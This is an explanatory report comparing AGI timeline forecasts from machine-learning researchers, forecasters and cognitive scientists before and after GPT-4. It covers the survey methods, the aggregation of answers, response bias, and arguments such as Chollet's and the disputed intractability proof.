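# AI timeline forecasts by discipline, before and after GPT-4

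## What the forecasts predict and how they are collected

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Most attention goes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Machine-learning researchers, cognitive scientists, economists, practised forecasters and staff at AI companies have all offered dates for AGI or something close to it. Most of them moved their dates nearer after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, but they still disagree by decades.

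Two forecasts from 2026 show how widely predictions can differ. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) when AGI would arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Six months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*.

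Part of the gap exists because the forecasts have different targets. Lifland and colleagues roughly define superhuman AI researchers as ones that a company would rather keep, after firing all its human researchers, than have the world's best humans and no AI. A system could meet that definition and still be bad at other work, such as law. But the gap remains when the targets are more similar. The same forecasters give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The median LEAP expert, even assuming that AGI comes this century, gives a 25% chance that it comes by 2039.

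### What counts as human-level AI

AGI has no standard definition, and the definitions in use differ enough to change a forecast's date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level in many domains. This is close to everyday usage, but forecasts that use it are hard to score because "most" and "many" are open to argument.

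LEAP's criteria for AGI are stricter. The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks.

The panelists were forecasting the year in which more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that such a system exists. That agreement could come some time after the system does. The 2050 date also assumes that the vote will go that way before 2100, which the median expert gave only an 80% chance. Someone who gave exactly those answers would put the unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, and would not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

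Two further terms come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran among published AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both terms, AI Impacts asked respondents to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. FAOL as worded therefore does not require economic deployment, although Sarma and colleagues describe it as requiring both deployment and capability.

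As defined, HLMI is a much harder target than LEAP's AGI. It covers every task, including physical ones, and the machine must be cheaper than a person, whereas LEAP's AGI can cost up to five times as much as a person. HLMI is easier in one respect, because the machine doesn't have to be on sale. Yet the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, three years before LEAP's date for AGI. The same survey put FAOL at 2116, though a world with HLMI would seem to have FAOL already, or nearly so. Comparing headline years without their definitions gives a false picture of which group is more cautious.

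### From answers to a date

"Median" has two meanings in this literature. It can be the middle answer in a group, or the year by which a single forecaster or combined curve gives a 50% chance. The median LEAP expert's forecast of 2050 uses both meanings, because each panelist names the year by which they give a 50% chance and the Institute reports the middle answer.

ESPAI gets to its date by a longer route. Grace's team asks each person for three pairs of a year and a probability. Half the respondents see fixed probabilities, and say how many years it will take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half see fixed years, and for HLMI give the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. (People who see fixed years tend to give later dates, which is a good reason to ask both ways.)

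The analysts then fit a curve to each person's three pairs. They use the gamma distribution, a family of smooth, lopsided curves with two adjustable numbers, one for shape and one for scale. They choose the two numbers that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers. The fitted curve gives each respondent a probability for every year, including years that nobody asked about, which makes the two halves of the sample comparable. Finally, the analysts average all the respondents' probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

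Suppose that three invented people answer the HLMI question. Ruth sees fixed probabilities and answers 4, 10 and 20 years. Piet sees the same version and answers 40, 100 and 200 years. Omar sees fixed years and answers 5% within 10 years, 25% within 20 and 70% within 40. A gamma curve close to Omar's answers crosses 50% at about 30 years, a figure he never gave. The fitted curves look like this:

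| Chance of HLMI within | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 50% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| Omar | 6% | 26% | 50% | 99% |
| Piet | 0% | 2% | 5% | 50% |
| Average | 19% | 39% | 51% | 83% |

The average crosses 50% after about 29 years, so a survey held in 2026 would report 2055.

Averaging the three people's own 50% years would let one extreme answer distort the result. Their average is 47 years, but if Piet's 50% year were ten times later, at 1,000, the average would be 347, whereas the averaged curve would move by only a year or two. Real respondents do give answers like that. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, re-examined the 2023 answers from people who were asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of FAOL. The median was 70 years, and the mean was about 784,000 years.

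Adamczewski also found faults in the fitting. A curve with two parameters cannot fit every set of three points exactly, and sometimes it misses badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance by year 150, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. These errors barely affect the aggregate forecast. The choice between the mean and the median of the curves matters more, but it mainly changes how wide the forecast looks and hardly moves the 50% year.

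In the example, Omar's curve is the middle one throughout. It reaches a 10% chance at about 12 years and a 90% chance at about 60. The averaged curve reaches those same levels at about 7 years and about 135. It is wider because it reflects the disagreement among the three people as well as each person's own uncertainty.

LEAP's organizers usually collect a 25%, a 50% and a 75% forecast from each panelist and report the median answer for each. Like Omar's range, the resulting range for AGI, 2039 to 2065, therefore shows how unsure a typical expert is, not how much the experts disagree. The shaded band around the average in ESPAI's published charts can be misread in a similar way, because it shows only how precisely the survey has measured that average. The band is thin because the survey has thousands of respondents. Adamczewski notes that a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves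 would cover almost the entire plot.

### The releases that forecasters reacted to

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot open to anyone, in November 2022, and the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. Both got most of their ability from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the text in a vast body of writing. In September 2024 the company previewed o1, the first of its "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and let them use more computation on each question (test-time compute). Agents followed in 2025 and 2026. These are models placed inside software, called scaffolding, that lets them run programs, browse the web and keep working on long tasks. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counts pretraining,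 reinforcement learning, test-time compute and scaffolding as the four drivers of progress, and finds that all four are still working.

AI Impacts ran the 2022 round of its ESPAI survey between June and August, before ChatGPT. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which experts and practised forecasters made and debated predictions, also finished before ChatGPT, at the end of October 2022. The next ESPAI round was in October 2023, seven months after GPT-4, and LEAP began in June 2025, when reasoning models were already in wide use. None of these surveys isolates the effect of GPT-4. Between the two ESPAI rounds, respondents also saw ChatGPT, two much-publicized open letters about AI safety and the first serious moves toward regulation, so "after GPT-4" also means after these other events.

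AI systems in December 2026 are very different from those that forecasters saw in 2022. AI agents now write and test software, and they do part of the research at the companies that build them. The evaluation group METR measures such systems by time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For software tasks at 80% success, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours in April 2026. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, and newer models have since exceeded that. Lifland and colleagues report METR's more recent estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

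### What a fair comparison needs

To learn whether economists, say, really expect slower progress than computer scientists, someone has to ask both groups the same question, at the same date, and without choosing either group for its opinions. The comparisons in circulation seldom manage this. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a widely read review from a careers-advice nonprofit, sets five groups side by side:

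| Group | Date | Target | 25% chance by | How people came to be in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | January 2025 | No clear definition | 2026 | They run firms that build AI |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | HLMI | About 2032 | Recent papers at leading venues |
| Users of Metaculus, a forecasting site | January 2025 | Four-part test, including robotics | 2027 | Volunteers, apparently keen on AI |
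| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | Same four-part test | 2047 | Record on political questions |
| Samotsvety, a forecasting team | 2023 | Same four-part test | About 2029 | Strong record and interest in AI |

Company leaders' forecasts in the table are 21 years earlier than those of the XPT superforecasters. But the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT about a system with robotic skills, while the leaders answered more than two years later about something they had not defined. The last two rows are a fairer comparison, since both groups have excellent forecasting records and used the same definition, but their forecasts are still 18 years apart. ChatGPT was released between the two forecasts, and Samotsvety's members had also engaged far more deeply with AI, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to timing and how much to differences between the groups.

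A superforecaster is a generalist with a proven record of accuracy. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) use the term only for people who qualified in one of two ways. Most finished in the top 2% for accuracy in at least one year of a tournament on world events run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The rest did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public site for similar questions. Their skill persisted over several years of such tournaments, but the questions were about geopolitics, a rather different subject from the arrival of AGI.

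ESPAI has the strongest sampling. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, in 2023 the team wrote to every author it could reach from six leading venues, around 20,000 people. It paid them to take part and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% responded, which leaves room for bias. The bias the team could measure was modest and did not favor short timelines, since researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia, who expect HLMI sooner, were somewhat less likely to reply. Everyone in the sample publishes in AI, which limits the survey's use for comparing disciplines.

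LEAP comes closest to a fair comparison of disciplines. Its 339 experts are computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, who answer identical questions in the same few weeks alongside a group of superforecasters. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the fields. However, the organizers did not choose the panel at random. They sought prominent people whom policymakers would consult, such as the most-cited scientists and key technical staff at leading AI companies, and these people may well hold different opinions from others in their fields. The panel also has no separate category for cognitive scientists, so there is no comparable figure for their views.

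## Machine-learning researchers: human-level AI by mid-century

Machine-learning researchers have an unusually long record of forecasts. Surveys of AI experts go back to at least 2009, and AI Impacts has asked them nearly the same questions four times since 2016. Their combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) stayed at about 2060 through 2022, then fell to 2047 after GPT-4.

The case for listening to machine-learning researchers is that they work with the technology and see where it fails. Grace and colleagues agree that this experience equips researchers to make educated guesses, but warn that they may lack general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. ESPAI therefore includes questions about narrow tasks as well as human-level AI. A task counts as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could get an AI to do it within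 a year if it chose to. The 2023 round covered 39 tasks, with around 250 estimates for each.

Respondents thought that 33 of the 39 were at least 50% likely to be feasible within ten years. Among these were folding laundry, coding an entire payment-processing site, and beating novices at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes of play, which would take much better learning from little experience. Grace and colleagues list the six that respondents placed further away:

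| Task | Years until a 50% chance, from 2023 |
|---|---|
| Work out the equations governing a virtual world after spending time in it | 12 |
| Replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper | 12 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 19 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 22 |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 |

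Apart from the wiring, these are all research or close to it. Respondents expressed the same belief when they named an occupation that machines will take over last. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, ahead of the life, physical and social sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. Researchers may know better than anyone how much their work demands, or they may overrate it, as people in most professions probably would.

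Grace's team also estimated a date indirectly, by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it and projecting the rest at the same pace. For example, if an area had covered a fifth of the distance in five years, the median time respondents had spent in their area, it would have 20 years to go. The median projection was 19 years. Respondents' direct answers put HLMI 24 years away, which fits quite well, since HLMI requires human-level performance in even the slowest areas. The projection does not account for acceleration, though, and 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, against 17% who said the first half.

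### Four rounds of one survey

| Round | Respondents | Where they had published | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | NeurIPS and ICML, two machine-learning conferences | 2061 | 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | The same two | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | The same two, three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR) | 2047 | 2116 |

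AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) calculates its 15% response rate from the 18,459 email addresses that worked. The 2016 rate was somewhat higher. Each person saw only some of the questions, so the 2023 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is based on 1,714 answers and the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) on 774.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019, between the first two rounds, and also got a forecast of 2060 for human-level machine intelligence. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that Zhang's team had changed the definition and reworded many questions, so the match may be partly luck. Still, these surveys show no sign that the field's timeline was shrinking before 2022, despite six years of rapid progress.

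In 2023, the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the forecast for FAOL 48 years earlier. The remaining wait fell by about 35% in both cases, from 37 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 to 93 for FAOL. Respondents seem to have shortened their timelines by the same proportion regardless of how distant they thought the milestone was. The year by which they gave HLMI a 10% chance moved less, from 2029 to 2027.

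The 48-year fall in the FAOL forecast is weaker evidence that opinion changed than the 13-year fall for HLMI. The FAOL date had moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, so part of its fall only reversed that rise, and the 2023 date is just 20 years earlier than the 2016 one. HLMI had no earlier rise to reverse. Median answers for FAOL show a similar change. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first round, gives a median of 100 years until a 50% chance of FAOL, and Adamczewski's reanalysis gives 70 years for 2023.

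AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and posted the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Not every forecast moved earlier, although the subtitle describes advanced AI as coming "sooner than we thought". Todd reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to solve an open mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty until about 2054, compared with about 2050 in the 2023 survey. That difference is too small to mean much, but another year of progress, including the first reasoning model, had not made respondents more optimistic about this task. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, the month the results appeared.

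Other experts were more divided. Sarma and colleagues note that in a 2025 LEAP survey, a quarter of the panel gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less.

### The tasks behind the dates

In 2023, the forecast dates for the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds moved earlier by an average of 1.0 year. Twenty-one moved earlier and eleven moved later. If researchers built up their HLMI forecasts from the tasks, the task dates should have fallen sharply, as the HLMI dates did.

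This is partly because most tasks were already close. If a task was eight years away in 2022 and its date then moved a year earlier, it was six years away in 2023, a cut of a quarter. But the comparison with 2016 is harder to explain this way. Grace and colleagues had forecasts from the first round for 18 tasks, and the dates for 15 of them had since moved later. Some slippage is natural when a task stays undone. Still, over seven years researchers became more optimistic about machines doing everything, even as they became less optimistic about most of the listed tasks. Their HLMI date must depend a good deal on a general impression of how AI is going.

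The size of the change varied by task. Among the nearer milestones, the forecast date fell most for writing fiction good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list, followed by translating a newly discovered language and automating the work of retail salespeople. The dates for winning the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for undergraduates, and for writing simple Python code from a specification also moved a lot. The dates changed least for playing the video game StarCraft at a top level from a view of the screen, assembling LEGO from instructions, driving trucks and folding laundry.

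This is roughly what one would expect from people who had spent the year with ChatGPT and GPT-4, which write prose and code but don't do physical tasks. There were two exceptions to the pattern. The forecast date for a two-legged robot beating humans in a five-kilometer city race moved earlier by more than the dates for most tasks. The date for writing a good high-school history essay moved less, perhaps because respondents already expected it so soon that the date could not move much earlier.

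Among the distant milestones, the forecast date for automating AI research moved further than the date for HLMI. AI research was also the only one of the survey's four occupations with an earlier date than in 2016. Researchers still thought their own work was hard to automate, but this was one of the beliefs they were revising fastest.

### New opinions or new respondents

AI Impacts does not survey the same people each round, and between 2022 and 2023 it expanded from two publication venues to six. If researchers at the four added venues expected human-level AI sooner than those at the original two, the forecast date could have moved earlier without anyone changing their mind.

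Grace's team found that respondents from the new and the old venues gave similar answers. The team also tested the answers of people who had named a number of years for each probability, and found that the fall was almost certainly not due to chance (p = .0001 for HLMI and .0052 for FAOL). The wording of the question did not produce the fall either. In 2023 the people who gave probabilities for fixed years reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 34 years, which was twice the 17 years from those who named the years themselves but still below the combined 37 years of 2022.

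A change in where respondents came from could not explain much either. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else. If their share of the sample had risen by 20 percentage points, the combined date would have moved by only about two years.

The remaining explanation is ordinary turnover, since the survey covers people who published in the previous year, and many of them are fairly new to their area. The published figures allow a rough estimate of its effect. In 2022 the combined forecast reached 10% in 2029 and 50% in 2060. A straight line between those points gives 33% for 2047, but such curves usually rise faster at first, so the real figure was probably nearer 40%. In the 2023 survey, the forecast for 2047 was 50%. If a quarter of the 2023 respondents were newcomers and everyone else still held the views of 2022, the newcomers would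 have needed to give HLMI an 80% chance by 2047, double their colleagues' figure. A split that wide is hard to believe, so most of the change must have come from people already in the field changing their minds.

The reason they did so is less certain. ChatGPT and GPT-4 are the obvious explanations, but some respondents may just have been following that year's general mood about AI.

### Who replies

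Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted responded, so the forecast leaves out the views of the rest. The best-known criticism concerns the survey's questions about human extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the concern that the 2023 round may have been biased toward alarm. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the results, suggested that researchers who do not worry about AI may never open the survey and would have answered differently. Another commenter asked what less biased source showed that most researchers were unconcerned. The first commenter's impression came from talking to two computer science professors.

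AI Impacts has defended its sample. A 15% response rate is normal or better for a survey sent to this many people, and a similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 got 4%. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the last page, and on average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Only 10% said they had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many AI safety campaigners the sample can contain. People who had hardly thought about those effects gave a median 5% risk of extinction or similar disaster, the same as the whole group.

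These are good replies about extinction, but they help less with dates. Even the vague invitation mentioned AI progress, so a researcher who thinks human-level AI is centuries off, or that forecasting it is silly, could have deleted the email for that reason. Sarma and colleagues raise a related worry that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

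Such a bias could make the 50% date years too early. If the 85% who did not reply would have given HLMI a 40% chance by 2047 instead of 50%, the figure for everyone would be about 41%. Researchers with first degrees from Asia replied at 84% of the average rate, which biases the result in the other direction. Women replied at only 66% of the average rate, but they make up about a tenth of the field. The difference the team noted in their answers was that they expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad.

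The shift from 2060 to 2047 is more reliable than either date. A bias equally strong in both surveys would have moved both forecasts and left most of the gap between them. For nonresponse to create the gap, far more skeptics would have had to ignore the 2023 survey than ignored the earlier one.

### Disagreement inside the field

Researchers' forecasts differ most clearly by region. In all three survey rounds from 2016 to 2023, those with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. In 2023 the gap was 11 years, nearly as large as the change in the whole field's forecast since 2022. Both groups publish at the same venues and read the same papers, so a difference in technical knowledge is an unlikely cause. AI Impacts has compared the views of academic and industry researchers on extinction, and both groups gave a median probability of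 at least 5%, but this is little evidence about their timelines.

Most of the disagreement is between individuals. Respondents knew this to some extent. When Grace and colleagues asked how far their views on the timing of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said not much, 46% a moderate amount and 10% a lot. The 2047 forecast for human-level AI is therefore an average that many researchers would reject, some because they think it is far too late.

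### Shorter timelines and doubts about scaling

In 2025, a presidential panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey on the future of AI research. About three quarters of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches, by using the same basic methods with more computing power and data, would yield AGI. This result can seem to contradict ESPAI, since researchers had just cut 13 years from their forecast after watching scaled-up language models succeed.

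However, ESPAI respondents estimated when HLMI would arrive by any route, while AAAI respondents judged whether one particular route would lead to AGI. A researcher who thinks new ideas are necessary can still expect those ideas soon.

A researcher in 2022 might have believed that human-level AI needed three more breakthroughs, each taking about 12 years, and was therefore 36 years away. After seeing GPT-4, she might decide that large-scale training has already delivered one of the three, perhaps the ability to use language flexibly, and expect a wait of 24 years. Her forecast would have moved about as far as the field's did, even though she still thinks that scaling alone will fail. She might shorten it again because more money and talent are going into AI, which should speed up each remaining breakthrough, or because AI tools are speeding up her own research.

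ESPAI offers some evidence on how much researchers credit to ideas, and it fits this story only partly. In 2023 Grace's team asked respondents to imagine that the past decade had supplied only half as much of each of five inputs: researcher effort, falling computing costs, work on training data, funding and better algorithms. Respondents thought that progress would have suffered most from a smaller fall in computing costs. Researcher effort and algorithms mattered least, although all five mattered a lot. So the field believes that it needs more ideas to reach human level, while giving ideas slightly less credit than cheap computing for how far it has come. (The question may have confused people. Suspiciously many answered that halving an input would have cost no progress at all, or all of it.)

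AI has progressed faster since the AAAI survey than the doubters' position would suggest. Todd finds that progress sped up after 2024 and then continued at the faster pace, although many forecasters had expected it to slow. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. By October, AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, the subject that ESPAI's respondents had placed furthest away.

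Whether this counts against the three quarters depends on what they meant by "current approaches". Reasoning models already existed when AAAI published the survey. If respondents were including reinforcement learning and test-time compute, the methods they doubted have gone much further than most of them can have expected. If they meant only larger models trained on more text, they could argue that they were right that something else was needed. But it arrived almost at once, which weakens any forecast that allowed a decade or more for each new idea. Either way, the need for further breakthroughs is now a weaker reason to forecast a late date than it seemed in early 2025. That reason could still hold for abilities that mathematics and programming don't test, such as wiring a house.

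## Cognitive scientists, linguists and neuroscientists: what intelligence is said to require

No survey on the scale of ESPAI has asked cognitive scientists when AGI will arrive. Cognitive science is the joint study of the mind by psychologists, linguists, neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists, and they have mostly offered arguments about what a mind needs. They typically start with something people do easily, such as learning a new game in minutes, attribute it to a capacity that machines lack, and conclude that AGI can't arrive until machines are given that capacity.

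The timeline depends on how hard the missing ingredient is to supply, and the arguments are much weaker on this point. Even an essential ingredient could appear next year as a by-product of training a larger network. Few of these scholars have published a date, so readers have to infer most of their forecasts.

### Early knowledge and causal models

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, gave one of the best-known lists of what AI lacked. They began with infants, who expect objects to persist and to be solid, and who understand that other people have goals and beliefs. This early knowledge speeds up later learning. A child who watches an expert play an unfamiliar video game can guess that the character is seeking rewards and avoiding harm, and can work out which objects are good before touching the controls.

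The rest of the list concerns learning. People build causal models, which are mental accounts of what causes what, and use them to explain events and imagine alternatives. They also build new ideas from familiar parts, and learning earlier tasks helps them learn new ones faster. Lake's team thought the neural networks of 2016 mainly recognized patterns and had few of these abilities. They concluded that machines would have to go beyond the engineering trends of the time to learn and think like people.

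This implies a delay, but two caveats make its length hard to estimate. Lake and colleagues left open whether infants are born with their knowledge or acquire it, and thought that future networks might learn such abilities from experience. They also limited the argument to AI that imitates people, citing a standard textbook's point that inventors achieved flight once they stopped copying birds. Someone could therefore accept the whole list and still expect AGI soon by another route.

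*Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018), a planning document for a program at the US defense research agency DARPA, summarizes the theory of core knowledge, which holds that infants have separate systems for reasoning about objects, agents and places, among other things, each with its own principles and limits. If evolution had to build each system, engineers may have to work out and copy them one at a time, which suggests slow progress. But the same document describes an early sign that networks could learn some of this knowledge. Researchers at DeepMind trained networks on videos of simple block worlds, then tested them with an adapted version of a test that psychologists use on infants, who tend to look longer at physically impossible events.

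### Systematic thought and hybrid systems

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn published what became the standard argument against neural networks as models of the mind. They observed that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", because thoughts have parts that people can rearrange. A system that stores symbols and combines them by rules has this ability automatically. A network might learn one sentence without the other, so if it handles both, either its training happened to produce that result or it works like a symbol system.

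Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument implies that better networks bring AGI no closer until they contain symbolic machinery. However, it allows a network to develop that machinery during training. If today's language models have done so, Fodor and Pylyshyn were right about thought, but anyone who used their argument to predict slow progress was wrong.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, now a professor emeritus at New York University, took up the argument in the 1990s. In one experiment he trained a simple network to copy numbers written in binary, but showed it only even ones. A person who saw 2 become 2, 4 become 4 and 10 become 10 would expect 7 to become 7. The network failed on odd numbers because every example had ended in the binary digit 0, so its answers did too. Marcus concluded that such networks don't reliably learn rules that apply to every input. He has argued ever since for hybrid systems,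 in which networks handle perception and association while symbolic programs handle rules and stored facts.

On this view, AGI will come only after developers change their approach, and enlarging language models mostly wastes time. Developers have let models write and run programs, which are symbolic tools, and in 2025 Marcus argued that this had vindicated the hybrid approach. He may be right, but if so, the missing component took only a few years to add, and the need for it no longer justifies a late forecast on its own.

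### A body and a world

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that four mistakes explain why forecasts of AI had so often been too early. One is treating success at a narrow task as a step toward general intelligence. She quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who likened this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

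People also assume that what they find hard must be hard for machines. Walking down a crowded street feels easy only because evolution has refined perception and movement for so long and people are unaware of the work their brains do. Researchers also describe programs with words such as "read" and "understand", which make the programs seem more like people than they are.

Mitchell says the remaining mistake is to think that intelligence is all in the brain. She cites evidence that the brain's systems for thought are richly linked to those for sensing and moving, and that people understand many abstract ideas through the body, as when they speak of grasping a point. She sees human intelligence as a tightly integrated system in which common sense may be inseparable from emotions, desires and a sense of self. If so, a machine without a body could still lack common sense, however powerful its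 hardware.

Mitchell forecast that AI's cycle of booms and busts would probably continue. She wrote that no one yet knew how to give machines an infant's basic knowledge, or the ability to form abstract concepts and analogies. This suggests a much longer wait than Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, predicted in 2008. Mitchell quotes him as expecting human-level AI in the mid-2020s.

All this evidence comes from people, who have always had bodies, so it can't show that every kind of mind needs one. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a report on a workshop that Mitchell opened, warns that it would be too hasty to treat such human traits as quirks, since any generally intelligent system might require them to some degree. That is fair, but it would be just as hasty to treat them as requirements.

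### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, a software engineer who draws on developmental psychology, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for what it knew at the start and how much experience it had. If two programs play chess equally well, but one learned from 100 games and the other from 100 million, the first is far more intelligent by his definition, provided that its designers didn't build in chess knowledge.

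He also created a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic knowledge of objects, numbers, geometry and goals. Because the rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, memorizing old answers should help little.

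It follows that skills acquired from vast amounts of data are poor evidence that AGI is near. Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* holds that language models respond to the examples in a prompt by retrieving and reapplying small functions they memorized in training, not by learning new skills. More training of the same kind would therefore leave them unable to handle anything truly new, and AGI would need a more efficient way to learn.

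Chollet's argument is easier to test than the others. Reasoning models have since solved most of the original ARC puzzles, at first with enormous amounts of computation, and his team has responded with harder sets. He has also proposed treating AGI as achieved once nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

### The claim that learning human cognition is intractable

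The arguments so far allow for AGI once someone finds the missing ingredient, but van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have formally proved that creating human-like or human-level cognition is intractable. A problem is intractable if the resources it requires grow so fast with its size that no realistic computer could solve it. Their paper, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, concludes that any AI systems built in the near future are at best "decoys". In a press release that ScienceBlog republished, the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest said that natural resources would run out long before machine learning produced AGI, which implies that machine learning will never produce it.

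Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out the proof before disputing it. It runs as follows:

1. Define the learning task. A developer can collect examples of situations paired with what people did in them. From these, a learning method must find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that picks suitable behavior slightly more often than random guessing would.
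2. Choose a problem already known to be intractable. Someone supplies strings of zeros and ones, each with a label of 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to tell which.
3. Suppose that an efficient method for the learning task exists. Give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behavior". If a perfect program exists, the method will find one that beats guessing, after several attempts if necessary. If no good program exists, it can't.
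4. Test whatever program it finds on new examples. The score reveals which promise was true, so the method has efficiently solved a problem that has no efficient solution. Therefore no such method exists.

The standard for success in the learning task is very low. In symbols, the program must satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B(s)] ≥ |B(s)| / |B| + ε(n)

where s is a situation, A(s) is the program's response, B(s) is the set of suitable responses, B is the set of all possible responses and n is the size of the situation's description. The fraction is the chance of picking a suitable response at random. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it stays above 1/nᵈ for some fixed number d once n is large. If n is 100 and d is 2, the program needs to beat guessing by only one time in 10,000. A few hundred million new examples would be enough to detect that, which is a lot but feasible. Since even this much is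 supposed to be intractable, matching people closely would be harder still.

Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, objects that the proof begins with a developer who wants a method that works on human behavior, but its contradiction requires a method that works on any data a reasonably fast program could generate. Human behavior is highly structured. Human chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. A method could therefore be excellent at learning human behavior and useless on arbitrary data, which could come from a cryptographic hash function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can recover the pattern. The proof therefore shows only that no efficient method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

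To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behavior in it with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Every step still holds, so the proof would establish that computers can't learn to classify those photographs, which they have been doing since 2012. The same reasoning would imply that learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones is intractable.

Guerzhoy doubts that human behavior must include the unlearnable patterns, which a defender could argue follows from people's ability to carry out any algorithm. People have little working memory and usually write down their intermediate steps, and a learner that saw those steps would have an easier task. Most algorithms people execute may also already exist as computer code. He adds that any real learning method has inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to learn some patterns over others. The networks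 that first mastered ImageNet had a design well suited to images, and some other design might suit human behavior.

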